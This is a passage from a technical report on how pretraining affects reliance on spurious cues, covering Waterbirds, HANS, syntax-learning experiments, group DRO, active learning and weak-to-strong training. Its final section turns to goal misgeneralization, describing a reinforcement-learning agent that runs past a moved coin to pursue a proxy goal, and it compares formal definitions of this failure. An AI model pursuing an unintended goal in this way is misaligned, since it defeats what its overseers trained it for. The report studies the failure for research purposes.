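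Adding a yellow square 40 pixels wide, which covers about 3% of a Waterbirds image, raised confidence in "landbird" by 12 points in networks trained from scratch and lowered it by 4 points in pretrained ones. Adding a face raised that confidence by up to 4 points in pretrained networks and changed it by about 1 point in networks trained from scratch. These effects depend on the size of the patch, and the paper also gives a smaller set of figures, in which yellow raised confidence by 9 points in networks trained from scratch and lowered it by 2 in pretrained ones, while faces raised it by 3 points in pretrained networks and didn't change it in the others. Larger patches widened the gap between the two kinds of network. Pretrained ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s gave similar results, so the effect isn't specific to one size of network.

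Goldfinches and many warblers are yellow and few seabirds are, so a network that responds to yellow has a crude substitute for the core feature. The average accuracies of the from-scratch networks gave no evidence that they used the bird at all, but the yellow patch suggests that they did learn a little about its color. They didn't tie the color to birds, since training images with yellow objects in the background also strongly influenced these predictions.

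Pretraining on ImageNet made faces easy to detect, but it can't have taught the pretrained networks that faces go with landbirds, because they get a new final layer for Waterbirds. They probably learned that link from Waterbirds, perhaps because people appear more often in its land photographs. Consistent with this, training images with faces strongly influenced the pretrained networks' predictions on test images with faces. The from-scratch networks trained on the same photographs but made little use of faces, presumably because 4,795 images are too few to learn what a face looks like.

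Both effects are changes in confidence, and a shift of 4 points will change few answers. The background remains the much stronger cue. But worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds groups the images only by bird and background, so it can't show whether a network has switched from one minor cue to another.

### Cues from pretraining that the new data never test

A pretrained model can also carry over a cue from pretraining that the new training data don't support at all. *LEVI* (Roh, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows how this works in a linear model, building on an earlier result by Xue and colleagues. Its example is a classifier for photographs of ducks, in which pretraining has taught the model to rely on backgrounds and most of the ducks in the new data are white.

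Suppose the score is a weighted sum of three features, each $+1$ or $-1$: a pond background, the shape of a duck, and white plumage. The pretrained weights are $(1,0,0)$. The new photographs all come from a studio, where the background feature is 0. In these photographs, every duck is white and no other animal is. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its feature's value, so the background weight stays at 1. The other two features always agree with the label, so their weights grow together. With squared error, they stop growing when their sum reaches 1.

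| Model | Final weights | Score for a white duck on grass | Score for a brown duck on grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch, starting at zero | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | +1 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | −1 |

The fine-tuned model has kept the background cue and added the color cue. Its output favors neither class for the white duck and is wrong for the brown one. The from-scratch model has only the color cue and does better on both. Fine-tuning preserves the background weight because the training data never vary in that direction, as in the theorem on starting weights.

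A model keeps relying on a pretraining cue after fine-tuning only if the fine-tuning data contain no examples where that cue predicts the wrong label. If the new photographs showed ducks and other animals equally often on ponds and on grass, the background would cause errors during training and its weight would fall to zero.

Roh and colleagues also fine-tuned a T5 language model to recommend movies and products, and tested it under 20 distribution shifts. On the shifted data, it performed worse than both the original pretrained model and a model trained from scratch on the same recommendations. Cues accumulated from both pretraining and fine-tuning could explain this, but the comparison doesn't identify any particular cue, and fine-tuning can also do harm by distorting useful features. As a remedy, the researchers combined layers of the pretrained model with a small model trained from scratch,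 reasoning that neither should have the other's cues.

### More pretraining text, more reliance on grammar

Experiments on language can vary the amount of pretraining instead of only comparing pretrained models with models trained from scratch. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Learning Which Features Matter* with RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. They pretrained three models at each of four data sizes (1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words). They also tested the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

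They fine-tuned each model on sentence classification tasks in which either a grammatical rule or a surface cue could predict the labels. In one task, the sentences labeled 1 all have a main verb ending in "-ing" and contain the word "the", while the sentences labeled 0 have neither property. Other surface cues included sentence length and whether the words were capitalized like a title. Pairing each of four rules with each of five cues gave 20 tasks.

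The rule and the cue give opposite answers on the test sentences, which may, for example, have an "-ing" main verb but no "the". The linguistic bias score is the correlation between the model's answers and the rule's. It is 1 if the model always follows the rule, −1 if it always follows the cue, and 0 if it has no overall preference.

In further runs, Warstadt's team replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the roughly 10,000 sentences in each training set (about 10, 30 or 100 sentences) with conflict examples labeled according to the rule.

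| Words of pretraining text | Share of conflict examples at which the rule begins to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | The shift is incomplete even at 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already partway there at 0% |

Models' preferences also depended on the cue. Most models ignored sentence length even without conflict examples, but they strongly preferred title-style capitalization to grammar. RoBERTa-base usually followed the grammatical rule instead of the word "the", even when "the" matched the label in every training sentence. None of the models with less pretraining did this.

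The models could learn most of the rules long before they preferred them. When the labels fit only the rule, nearly all the models learned it, though two of the rules took about 100 million words of pretraining. Warstadt's team left out models that failed this check, so the table doesn't simply record when each rule became learnable. They conclude that most of the pretraining text goes toward learning which features matter. However, the check shows that a model can learn the rule from thousands of clear examples but doesn't measure how easily, so the rule may have kept getting easier to learn as pretraining continued.

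The models also differ in more than the amount of pretraining text. Those pretrained on less text were often smaller, and RoBERTa-base was pretrained on news and web pages as well as books and Wikipedia.

A later test makes the trend look less dependable. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes a 2023 competition to train language models on small amounts of text, in which the organizers reused six of the 20 tasks. Llama 2 70B, with two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of pretraining, had an average score of −0.24, and RoBERTa-base had −0.37. One entry, ELC-BERT, averaged 0.10 after training on far less text. (The competition's main results list higher averages, probably because they include the tasks with unambiguous labels.)

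Results on individual tasks varied widely around these averages. The first task below concerns the control construction, in which two verbs share a subject, as in "Sue is eager to sleep".

| Rule and competing cue | Llama 2 70B | RoBERTa-base | ELC-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control construction, or the word "the" | 0.93 | 0.46 | −0.51 |
| "-ing" main verb, or the word "the" | −0.77 | −0.95 | 0.71 |
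| "-ing" main verb, or "the" before "a" | −0.96 | −0.94 | 0.97 |

Llama 2 and ELC-BERT had opposite preferences on all three. RoBERTa-base's score of −0.95 is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that it usually ignored "the", although the organizers changed the fine-tuning setup and removed sentences with rare words. More pretraining text can shift a model toward grammar, but the architecture and the particular pair of features can matter at least as much. Llama 2 is much less capable than today's models, so its scores are weak evidence of their preferences.

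### Extractability and evidence

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts from a puzzle about BERT. After fine-tuning on MultiNLI, BERT treats "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences share all their words. Yet a classifier can read who did what to whom from BERT's features with over 90% accuracy. The training data even contain counterexamples to the word-overlap cue, since 10% of the examples with overlapping words aren't labeled "entailment".

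Their proposal is that two quantities predict which feature a fine-tuned model will use. One is the evidence against the cue, measured as the share of training examples that have the cue without the core feature. The other is how extractable each feature is before fine-tuning. To measure it, they divide labeled examples into blocks and train a classifier on the blocks seen so far. They then count the bits needed to encode the next block's labels using its predictions:

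$$\mathrm{MDL}=\sum_i -\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i\mid x_i).$$

Here $\theta_{i-1}$ is the classifier trained on all blocks before block $i$. This total, the minimum description length, is low if a classifier learns the feature accurately from few examples. The cue's total divided by the core feature's total is above 1 when the core feature is easier to extract.

They first tested the idea on a small network trained from scratch to classify sequences of ten numbers. The cue was always whether a 2 appeared. When the core feature was whether a 1 appeared, which is about equally easy, the network stopped making errors on cue-only examples once these made up 0.1% of the training set. When the core feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, that feature needed about a thousand times as many bits as the cue, and the network kept relying on the cue even when a large share of the training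 examples contradicted it.

To test pretrained language models, Lovering and colleagues built 20 datasets of 2,000 sentences each. The models had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, with cues such as sentence length or a particular opening word. For each dataset, the researchers recorded the smallest share of cue-only examples at which the model became almost perfect, then compared that share with the extractability ratio. A negative correlation means that models need less evidence when the core feature is relatively easy to extract.

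| Pretrained model | Rank correlation between extractability ratio and evidence needed |
|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 |
| T5 | −0.67 |
| LSTM with GloVe word vectors | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 |

When the core feature was easier to extract than the cue, the models used the core feature even though no training example contradicted the cue. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the result to models fine-tuned with rewards instead of labeled examples.

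Lovering's team note that they haven't shown that extractability is the cause. Their measure also closely resembles the behavior it predicts. To count bits, they trained the whole model, not just a classifier on frozen features. For the core feature in the language experiments, they trained it to separate cue-only sentences from sentences with both features, which is nearly what the model learns from cue-only examples during fine-tuning. Some correlation was therefore expected. The measure is still useful for predicting which features a model will use, but it gives only limited insight into why.

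The same account could explain why RoBERTa models pretrained on more text needed fewer conflict examples. If pretraining makes grammatical rules easier to extract, a model will start to prefer them without separately learning that grammar matters more than capitalization.

### Turning statements into questions

Producing a sentence is a stricter test of whether a model uses sentence structure than classifying one, since word patterns alone may be enough to reject many bad sentences. To turn "My unicorn that hasn't amused the yaks has eaten" into a question, English speakers move "has" to the front, because it belongs to the main verb. A simpler rule would move the first auxiliary in the sentence, here "hasn't". Both rules fit the training examples if the main verb's auxiliary is always the first one in the original sentence.

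McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained networks from scratch on this task. The networks read a sentence one word at a time and then wrote the corresponding question. Most preferred the simpler rule, but the preference varied greatly with the architecture. LSTMs, a standard design, typically moved the main auxiliary in 5% or fewer of the test sentences. GRUs, a similar design, did so in 1% of them in their basic form and in 78% with a mechanism that let them look back at words by position. Another design ranged from 17% to 90% depending only on the random seed, which set the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

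Only networks that received each sentence's grammatical tree followed the structural rule on both this task and a second one, which involved changing a verb's tense. McCoy and colleagues concluded that humanlike generalization from text might require this kind of built-in structure.

Pretraining can also lead models to prefer a structural rule over a simpler one. In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned four pretrained models on forming questions and on turning active sentences into passives. In the passive task, the simpler rule moves the second noun phrase to the front, while the correct, structural rule moves the object. Small networks trained from scratch followed the structural rule in 4% to 11% of English test sentences and the simpler rule in nearly all the others. The pretrained models mostly followed the structural rule.

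Those models were also much larger, so Mueller's team repeated the training with the same architectures, starting from random weights. The table gives the average accuracy of the pretrained versions on the English tasks and the highest accuracy the randomly initialized versions reached in up to 500 passes through the data.

| Model | Questions, pretrained | Questions, random weights | Passives, pretrained | Passives, random weights |
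|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 87% | 48% | 100% | 25% |
| mT5 | 99% | 50% | 100% | 25% |
| BART | 96% | 40% | 100% | 30% |
| mBART | 59% | 48% | 80% | 29% |

Size alone therefore doesn't produce the structural rule, though pretraining gives mBART only a small advantage on questions. The large networks with random weights didn't converge on the simpler rule either. Mueller and colleagues suspect that networks of that size would need orders of magnitude more training data to learn any stable rule.

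They also checked whether mT5 could have learned the answer directly from examples in its pretraining text. In a sample of 118 million English sentences from that text, they found 13 cases of a statement with two auxiliaries next to its matching question, and all 13 fit both rules. They estimate that mT5 was trained on about two examples that distinguish the rules, if any.

The pretraining text contains many well-formed questions, so the models might have produced whichever output most resembled that text. Mueller's team consider this unlikely because the models had to produce the first word before the rest of the question, and they sometimes left a second copy of the auxiliary in its original position, which is ungrammatical.

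### Easier to use, whether intended or not

Some features are easier than others to decode from a network with random weights. Hermann and Lampinen, in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), found that when several features predict the label, training favors the one that was most decodable before training began, sometimes even when a harder feature predicts the label better. Pretraining changes which features are easy to use before fine-tuning begins.

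A small calculation shows how this could produce both results from the image edits. Suppose that three features always match the label in training, the extractor is frozen, and the final layer starts at zero. Each feature's share of the score is then proportional to the square of its strength in the extractor's representation. The strengths below are invented for illustration.

| Feature | Strength, random start | Share of score | Strength, pretrained | Share of score |
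|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 1 | 96% | 1 | 9% |
| Shape of the bird | 0.2 | 4% | 3 | 82% |
| Human face | 0 | 0% | 1 | 9% |

Yellow loses most of its influence because bird shape has become much easier to use, even though the extractor represents yellow just as strongly as before. Faces gain influence because the extractor can now represent them. The calculation doesn't explain why a yellow patch slightly lowered the pretrained networks' confidence in "landbird". That may have to do with how an object-recognition network processes the patch.

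A network can learn two features and still treat them unequally. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes networks that had learned both an easy feature and a hard one. New classifiers were trained on these networks' representations to predict a label that both features predicted, and they inherited the bias in how the networks represented the two features.

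In the diagonal linear networks discussed earlier, fine-tuning favors features that mattered in pretraining. Anguita and colleagues show that the strength of this preference also depends on how the initial weights are divided between the layers. If nearly all the initial weight is in the second layer, the preference almost disappears.

They also prove that fine-tuning loses any tendency to rely on only a few features under the largest possible reduction in penalty, where doubling a feature's pretrained coefficient halves the penalty for using it. Fine-tuning then spreads the score over all the inherited features that fit the labels, which can include cues.

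The cost formula does not depend on whether a feature is the intended one. An ImageNet backbone's bird features help when the task is to classify the bird, but when Kirichenko's team trained networks to classify the background, those features led the networks to rely on the bird instead.

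## How each kind of model uses the examples that break the correlation

Most remedies for reliance on a spurious cue add conflict examples, give them more weight, or fit a new final layer to data where they are as common as other examples. How much a network gains from a conflict example depends on what the network can already represent. A pretrained network that misclassifies a gull in a forest can correct the mistake by giving its bird feature more weight, which also helps it classify other gulls in forests. A network without a bird feature has to learn one or memorize the photograph.

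### Conflict examples that occur naturally

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) argue that pretrained language models are more robust because they generalize from the few conflict examples already in their training data. To study word overlap, the cue that misled BERT in the lawyer-and-judge example, they trained models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS. HANS consists of sentence pairs with high overlap, and the first sentence implies the second in only half of them, so a model that relies entirely on overlap scores 50%.

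| Model | Accuracy on MultiNLI | Accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, random weights | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-Base, pretrained | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-Large, pretrained | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-Base, pretrained | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-Large, pretrained | 89.1% | 77.1% |

Of the 393,000 training pairs, 727 (0.2%) have complete overlap but no implication. To find out whether such pairs explain the scores, Tu's team removed pairs without an implication, starting with those that had the most overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, about 25,000 pairs, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50%, no better than the randomly initialized one. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not lower accuracy.

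The 25,000 pairs include many with only partial overlap, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the 727. It does show that these models needed evidence against the cue. Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining doesn't enable models to extrapolate to patterns absent from the fine-tuning data. This is too strong as a general claim, since the T5 models of Mueller and colleagues usually formed questions correctly after fine-tuning on examples that fit both rules. The extractability account from the previous section could explain the difference. Word overlap is very easy to extract, so a model may need counterexamples before it relies on anything else.

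Training on the same 727 pairs didn't improve the randomly initialized BERT's performance on HANS, but that model had also learned much less of the task. Its failure shows that conflict examples are of little use to a network that can't represent the core feature, not that every network trained from scratch would ignore them.

Pretraining didn't help on a similar test with paraphrases. The training data were pairs of Quora questions, in which two questions made of the same words nearly always mean the same thing. The test pairs came from PAWS, a dataset in which swapping words often changes the meaning. The randomly initialized BERT scored 40.6%, and the pretrained models scored between 36.1% and 42.6%.

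The Quora data contain only 247 conflict examples (0.07%), and the core feature is harder to learn. When Tu's team trained models directly on about 12,000 examples of each test, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 for HANS, and have more complex grammar. A pretrained model can therefore need many conflict examples too, if the core feature is hard for it to learn.

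Conflict examples also take longer to learn than the rest. Pretrained BERT-Base stopped improving on MultiNLI after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Earlier experiments that fine-tuned the same model for less time had reached only 53.8% on HANS. An experimenter who stops training when ordinary accuracy levels off will therefore underestimate what a pretrained model can learn from conflict examples.

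### Choosing which examples to label

When labels are expensive, active learning can find useful examples by using a partly trained model to help choose which images a person should label next. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to Waterbirds with BiT, a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

1. Fine-tune the pretrained model on 40 labeled training images.
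2. Run it on the unlabeled training images and find the five for which its highest class probability is lowest.
3. Add those five images with their correct labels, and fine-tune the original model again on the enlarged set.
4. Repeat until the set has grown by 320 images.

They compared this with adding images at random. On validation images with balanced backgrounds, choosing the images the model was least confident about raised average accuracy by 11 points. This method needed only a fifth of the labels to match the final accuracy of random choice. Accuracy on the two conflict groups rose by 25 points on average. These groups make up half of the validation set, so they account for essentially the whole gain. In a smaller experiment that ended with 96 labeled images, average accuracy was 85.6%, compared with 69.9% for random choice.

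The pretrained model succeeded because the images it classified with low confidence were disproportionately conflict images, both landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Its advantage over random choice grew as Tamkin's team made conflict images rarer. Randomly initialized versions of the same networks did no better with active learning than with random choice, and sometimes did worse, even after the team tried a range of training settings. On Waterbirds, the randomly initialized network selected too many images with water backgrounds, whichever bird they showed.

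The simplified network from earlier in the report explains both patterns. Its confidence depends on the size of the score, which is $w_c a+w_s d$ when bird and background agree and $|w_c a-w_s d|$ when they conflict. If each feature contributes 2, the network is 98% confident when they agree and 50% confident when they conflict. If the background still contributes 2 but the bird contributes nothing, the network is 88% confident in both cases, so its confidence can't be used to identify the conflict images.

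A network that uses only the background would still be less confident on water than on land, because water predicts the type of bird less reliably. Selecting the least confident images would therefore pick water backgrounds, as it did with the randomly initialized network. About 15% of the selected images would be landbirds on water, but none would be waterbirds on land, the rarest group and the one for which the background is most misleading.

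Tamkin and colleagues propose a related reason, that pretraining makes the relevant features linearly separable. They fitted a linear classifier to each network's features to distinguish the four combinations of bird and background. Before any fine-tuning, the classifier averaged 40.2% accuracy on the pretrained network and 31.1% on the randomly initialized one, compared with 25% for guessing.

They describe the pretrained features as far more separable, but 40.2% is surprisingly low, since other teams predicted the type of bird from a frozen ImageNet ResNet-50 with a worst-group accuracy of about 88%. The classifiers behind the 40.2% figure were probably poorly fitted, so the fact that the networks differ is better evidence than the size of the difference.

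Pretraining helps active learning only if it supplies relevant features. On satellite images (FMoW) and a dataset of tissue samples with tumors, active learning with pretrained BiT did no better than random selection, and sometimes did worse. On photographs from wildlife cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k benefited from active learning, but one pretrained on the smaller standard ImageNet did not. Waterbirds is an especially favorable case because it overlaps with ImageNet-21k.

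LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, instead select the held-out examples on which a fine-tuned network's outputs differ most from those of a copy saved earlier in training, and use them to fine-tune the final layer. The worst group made up a larger share of the selected examples than of the held-out data. With as few as 20 labels, the method produced results close to those of ordinary last-layer retraining.

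Selecting examples by disagreement gave higher worst-group accuracy than random selection, at 93.0% versus 91.1% on Waterbirds and 83.9% versus 80.2% on CelebA, but the benefit is less clear than it first appears. The Waterbirds held-out set already has balanced backgrounds, so a random sample also contains many conflict images. All these networks were pretrained, and the proof that disagreement favors minority examples assumes a linear model that already has a core feature.

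### Reweighting the groups

When the training set has group labels, an experimenter can make the conflict examples count for more. Group DRO does this through its worst-group objective, which in full is

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\max_g\left[L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right]$$

Here $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$, $n_g$ is the number of training examples in that group, and the experimenter chooses $C\ge 0$. The added term gives small groups extra priority, because a network can fit a few examples well without doing well on new ones. With $C=1$, the term is 0.13 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.02 for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

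Izmailov and colleagues compared group DRO with ERM before and after refitting the final layer. All the networks in the table started from pretrained weights. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the spurious cue is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims.

| Dataset | ERM | ERM, retrained | Group DRO | Group DRO, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9% | 91.1% | 90.7% | 89.9% |
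| CelebA | 44.0% | 89.4% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| FMoW | 31.4% | 41.6% | 33.1% | 42.5% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| CivilComments | 61.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 77.3% |

Group DRO clearly outperforms ERM on every dataset except FMoW, but retraining the final layer nearly eliminates the advantage. The earlier conclusion that group DRO mainly improves the final layer therefore extends beyond Waterbirds. The group DRO results rely on early stopping. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 68.5%, no better than with ERM.

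The near-tie after retraining may not hold for networks trained from scratch. Once such a network has learned the Waterbirds background, the pull toward the bird feature under ERM falls to 424, by the estimate in the section on training from scratch. If all four groups instead have equal weight, a simpler scheme than group DRO, the background no longer predicts the label. Learning it then can't reduce the loss, so the pull toward the bird feature stays at 2,398, nearly six times as strong. A pretrained network gains little from the stronger pull because it already has the bird feature, but a network trained from scratch may need it to learn that feature.

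Reweighting, however, doesn't add new images. Half of the total weight now rests on 240 photographs, and each waterbird on land counts as much as 21 average images, which pushes training strongly toward memorizing it. Group DRO from scratch would therefore probably not solve the main problem on Waterbirds, which seems to be scarce data. It should improve the features most where data are plentiful and the cue is nearly perfect, as in the Dominoes images of cars and trucks at very high correlations. There, group DRO could still beat ERM after retraining.

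For pretrained networks, whether conflict examples are new to the network can matter more than how many there are. LaBonte and colleagues set aside 5% of the training set and used it only to refit the final layer, weighting the classes equally but ignoring the groups. On Waterbirds, this is about 240 images, perhaps a dozen of them conflict images. Compared with class-balanced training on all the data, the split raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points on three datasets but lowered it on MultiNLI.

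They do not establish the reason. Memorization is plausible, because a network that has memorized a conflict image makes no error on it, which leaves nothing to correct. The network still makes errors on new conflict images, and a better final layer can correct those errors if the features are good.

This may also resolve a disagreement about how to balance the groups. Kirichenko and colleagues consider it very important to discard majority examples instead of drawing minority examples more often. LaBonte's team drew minority examples more often and still got 92.4% on Waterbirds and 87.0% on CelebA, close to the usual results. They used held-out data and trained only the final layer, so the network had less opportunity to memorize the repeated examples.

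### Remedies tested from both starting points

Few experiments test the same remedy on both pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch. The clearest case is last-layer retraining. It works for both networks on CelebA, where both have a good hair-color feature, but only for the pretrained network on Waterbirds.

*Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2024) tests LBC, a method that uses an existing network to estimate which image attributes are spurious and then trains a more robust classifier. The images are ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes. The paper compares three networks as LBC's starting point.

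| Network given to LBC | Validation accuracy | Unbiased accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, no training | 46.4% | 43.9% |
| ERM from random weights | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| ERM from ImageNet weights | 97.0% | 96.0% |

An untrained network gives LBC only noisy information about which attributes are spurious. After ordinary training on the target data, a randomly initialized network does nearly as well as a pretrained one. The pretrained network also has an unfair advantage here, because the target images come from ImageNet.

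The comparison doesn't include the same networks without LBC, so it doesn't measure how much LBC adds to each one. It still suggests that a remedy that needs an informative first model can work without pretraining if the target data are enough to learn the task. Active learning on Waterbirds doesn't meet this condition because the first model is trained on only 40 labeled images.

### New final layers for a corrected network

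In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) froze the features of a network trained with group DRO on CelebA and fitted a new final layer. Worst-group accuracy was only 40.7%, whereas Izmailov's team got 91.1% from the same kind of test. The 40.7% result at first seems to contradict the comparison of group DRO with ERM.

The main difference is that Izmailov's team fitted the new layer to balanced data, while Deng's team fitted it to the original training data, in which blond men are rare. The table also includes their other tests of the same networks, including one in which they resumed ordinary training of the whole network for 30 epochs (passes through the data). BFR is a penalty they propose adding to group DRO.

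| Worst-group accuracy with | ERM | Group DRO | Group DRO with BFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original final layer | 43.9% | 86.3% | 88.0% |
| A new layer fitted to biased data | 40.0% | 40.7% | 64.1% |
| A new layer fitted to balanced data | 83.3% | 81.3% | 84.4% |
| The whole network trained for 30 more epochs on biased data | 40.9% | 42.6% | 44.4% |

The features from ERM and group DRO are about equally good with balanced data, as in the earlier comparison, and about equally bad with biased data. Group DRO's advantage is in its original final layer, and replacing that layer without correcting the bias removes the advantage.

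Initialization probably doesn't explain the gap between 81.3% and 91.1%, because on CelebA the starting weights make little difference after balanced retraining. The paper doesn't specify the starting weights of the ResNet-18s in the table, though it describes its larger ResNet-50s as pretrained on ImageNet. The gap may come from the smaller network and the different fitting procedure.

BFR changes the features themselves. For each hair color $c$, it penalizes the squared distance between the average features of men and women:

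$$L_{\mathrm{BFR}}=\frac{1}{2k}\sum_{c}\big\lVert\mu_{c,\text{men}}-\mu_{c,\text{women}}\big\rVert^2$$

where $k$ is the number of features. In the simplified network, this amounts to shrinking the strength of the cue, so a new layer fitted to biased data has less of the cue to use. The penalty needs examples from the conflict groups to compute the averages, as well as a gender label for each training image.

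With BFR, a linear classifier's accuracy in predicting gender from the group DRO features fell from 92.5% to 72.2%. Always answering "woman" would score about 61%, the share of test images that show women, so BFR removed most but not all of the readily decodable information about gender. Accuracy in detecting lipstick also fell, from 88.4% to 67.8%, which could matter if someone reused the features for another task.

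The protection also depends on keeping the features frozen. When Deng and colleagues resumed ordinary training of the whole network, nearly all the benefit of group DRO disappeared, with or without BFR. One would expect this from the theorem on starting weights, since the training data still favor using gender. Combining BFR with last-layer retraining held up better, with a final worst-group accuracy of 63.5%, though that accuracy varied widely between runs.

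BFR has also worked on networks trained from scratch. Deng's team added a watermark to each ImageNet training image with probability one half and trained ResNet-50s from random weights. BFR raised accuracy on watermarked test images from 52.6% to 75.6% and left accuracy on clean images at 76.0%. On CelebA, adding BFR to ERM raised the worst-group accuracy of a pretrained ResNet-50 only from 49.1% to 50.6%. The tasks are too different to attribute the larger gain to random initialization. Also, if the watermark was equally common in every class, it did not predict the label and so was not a spurious cue.

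### Labels from a biased teacher

The conflict examples discussed so far mostly had correct labels. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model labels the data for a stronger one, to simulate people supervising models more capable than themselves. If the weaker model relies on the cue, its labels will be wrong most often on the conflict examples.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied this case with pairs of pretrained image models. They froze both models' features, fitted the teacher's final layer to correctly labeled data, then fitted the student's final layer to the teacher's labels for new images. They varied the share of minority examples in the teacher's data, $\eta_\ell$, and in the student's data, $\eta_u$.

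Their theory concerns linear regression on features that already contain the core feature. In the simplest case, the student has plenty of data, and the two models represent the difference between typical and atypical examples in unrelated ways. Apart from a common factor, their errors beyond the unavoidable noise are then

$$\text{teacher: } p_T+\kappa(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2,\qquad \text{student: } 1+\kappa(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2.$$

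Here $\eta_t$ is the minority share in the test data, $p_T\ge 2$ measures how complicated the teacher's representation is, and $\kappa$ measures how far apart that representation places typical and atypical examples.

Suppose the teacher learned from data with 5% minority examples, the test set is balanced, $p_T=2$ and $\kappa=10$. The teacher's error is 4.0. A student whose data also have 5% minority examples has an error of 1.0, while a student with balanced data has an error of 3.0. More minority examples make the student worse because the biased teacher is least reliable on them. For other values, the student can do worse than the teacher.

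The experiments on Waterbirds and three other image datasets followed the same pattern. More conflict examples helped the student when the teacher had learned from balanced data. When the teacher had learned from the usual biased data, the student outperformed it on all four datasets if the student's data were equally biased, but this advantage shrank as the student's data became more balanced.

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't need group labels. After the student has learned from the teacher's labels, they train it again on only the images it is most confident about, using a loss that penalizes confident disagreement with a label less heavily. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 21% compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training.

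When a biased teacher labels balanced student data, keeping only the images it labels with high confidence tends to remove conflict examples. Active learning instead adds conflict examples, which works because a person labels them correctly. A pretrained model's low confidence can help find conflict examples in both cases, but the choice to add or discard them depends on whether a person or the teacher labels them.

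All the students in these experiments already had useful features. A student trained from scratch would have to learn the core feature from the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones, and neither the theory nor the experiments cover that case.

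## Goal misgeneralization: does the failure need a feature the model already has?

A classifier that relies on the background gives a wrong label, while an agent with the same fault may skillfully take wrong actions. In the best-known case, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the far right of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it and continued to the right-hand wall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses a moved-coin agent to explain goal misgeneralization. Did that agent recognize the coin and ignore it, or had it never learned to recognize coins?

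### Two definitions

The coin agent comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn a reward $R$. They define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which the agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns little $R$, apparently because it is pursuing a different reward $R'$.

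To make "appears to pursue" precise, they compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that the agent takes. One explanation is that it is pursuing some reward function. The other is that it is a "device", a fixed rule $d$ that turns each observation into an action:

$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is the prior probability of each reward function or rule. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its paths.

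Langosco's team checked this on scripted paths through a 20-by-20 grid. One script always took the shortest path to the goal's former location. The goal-directed explanation fitted these paths much better than the device explanation, with a negative log probability of 14.1 against 30. Another script moved at random unless it came across a memorized route, and there the device explanation fitted slightly better (69 against 72). The first script therefore counts as goal misgeneralization, even though it uses no information about where the goal is now.

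Rohin Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define goal misgeneralization for any learned model in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They call a model capable of a task in some setting if people can tune it to do the task well there quickly compared with learning the task from scratch, for example with a better prompt or by fine-tuning on a little data. A model's behavior is consistent with a goal if the model achieves that goal well without tuning.

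| Requirement | Langosco and colleagues | Rohin Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Reinforcement learning agent | Any learned model |
| Intended goal | Low reward at test | Test behavior is not consistent with it |
| Some other goal | Test behavior looks goal-directed | Test behavior is consistent with it |
| Capability to achieve the intended goal | No requirement | The model must have it at test |

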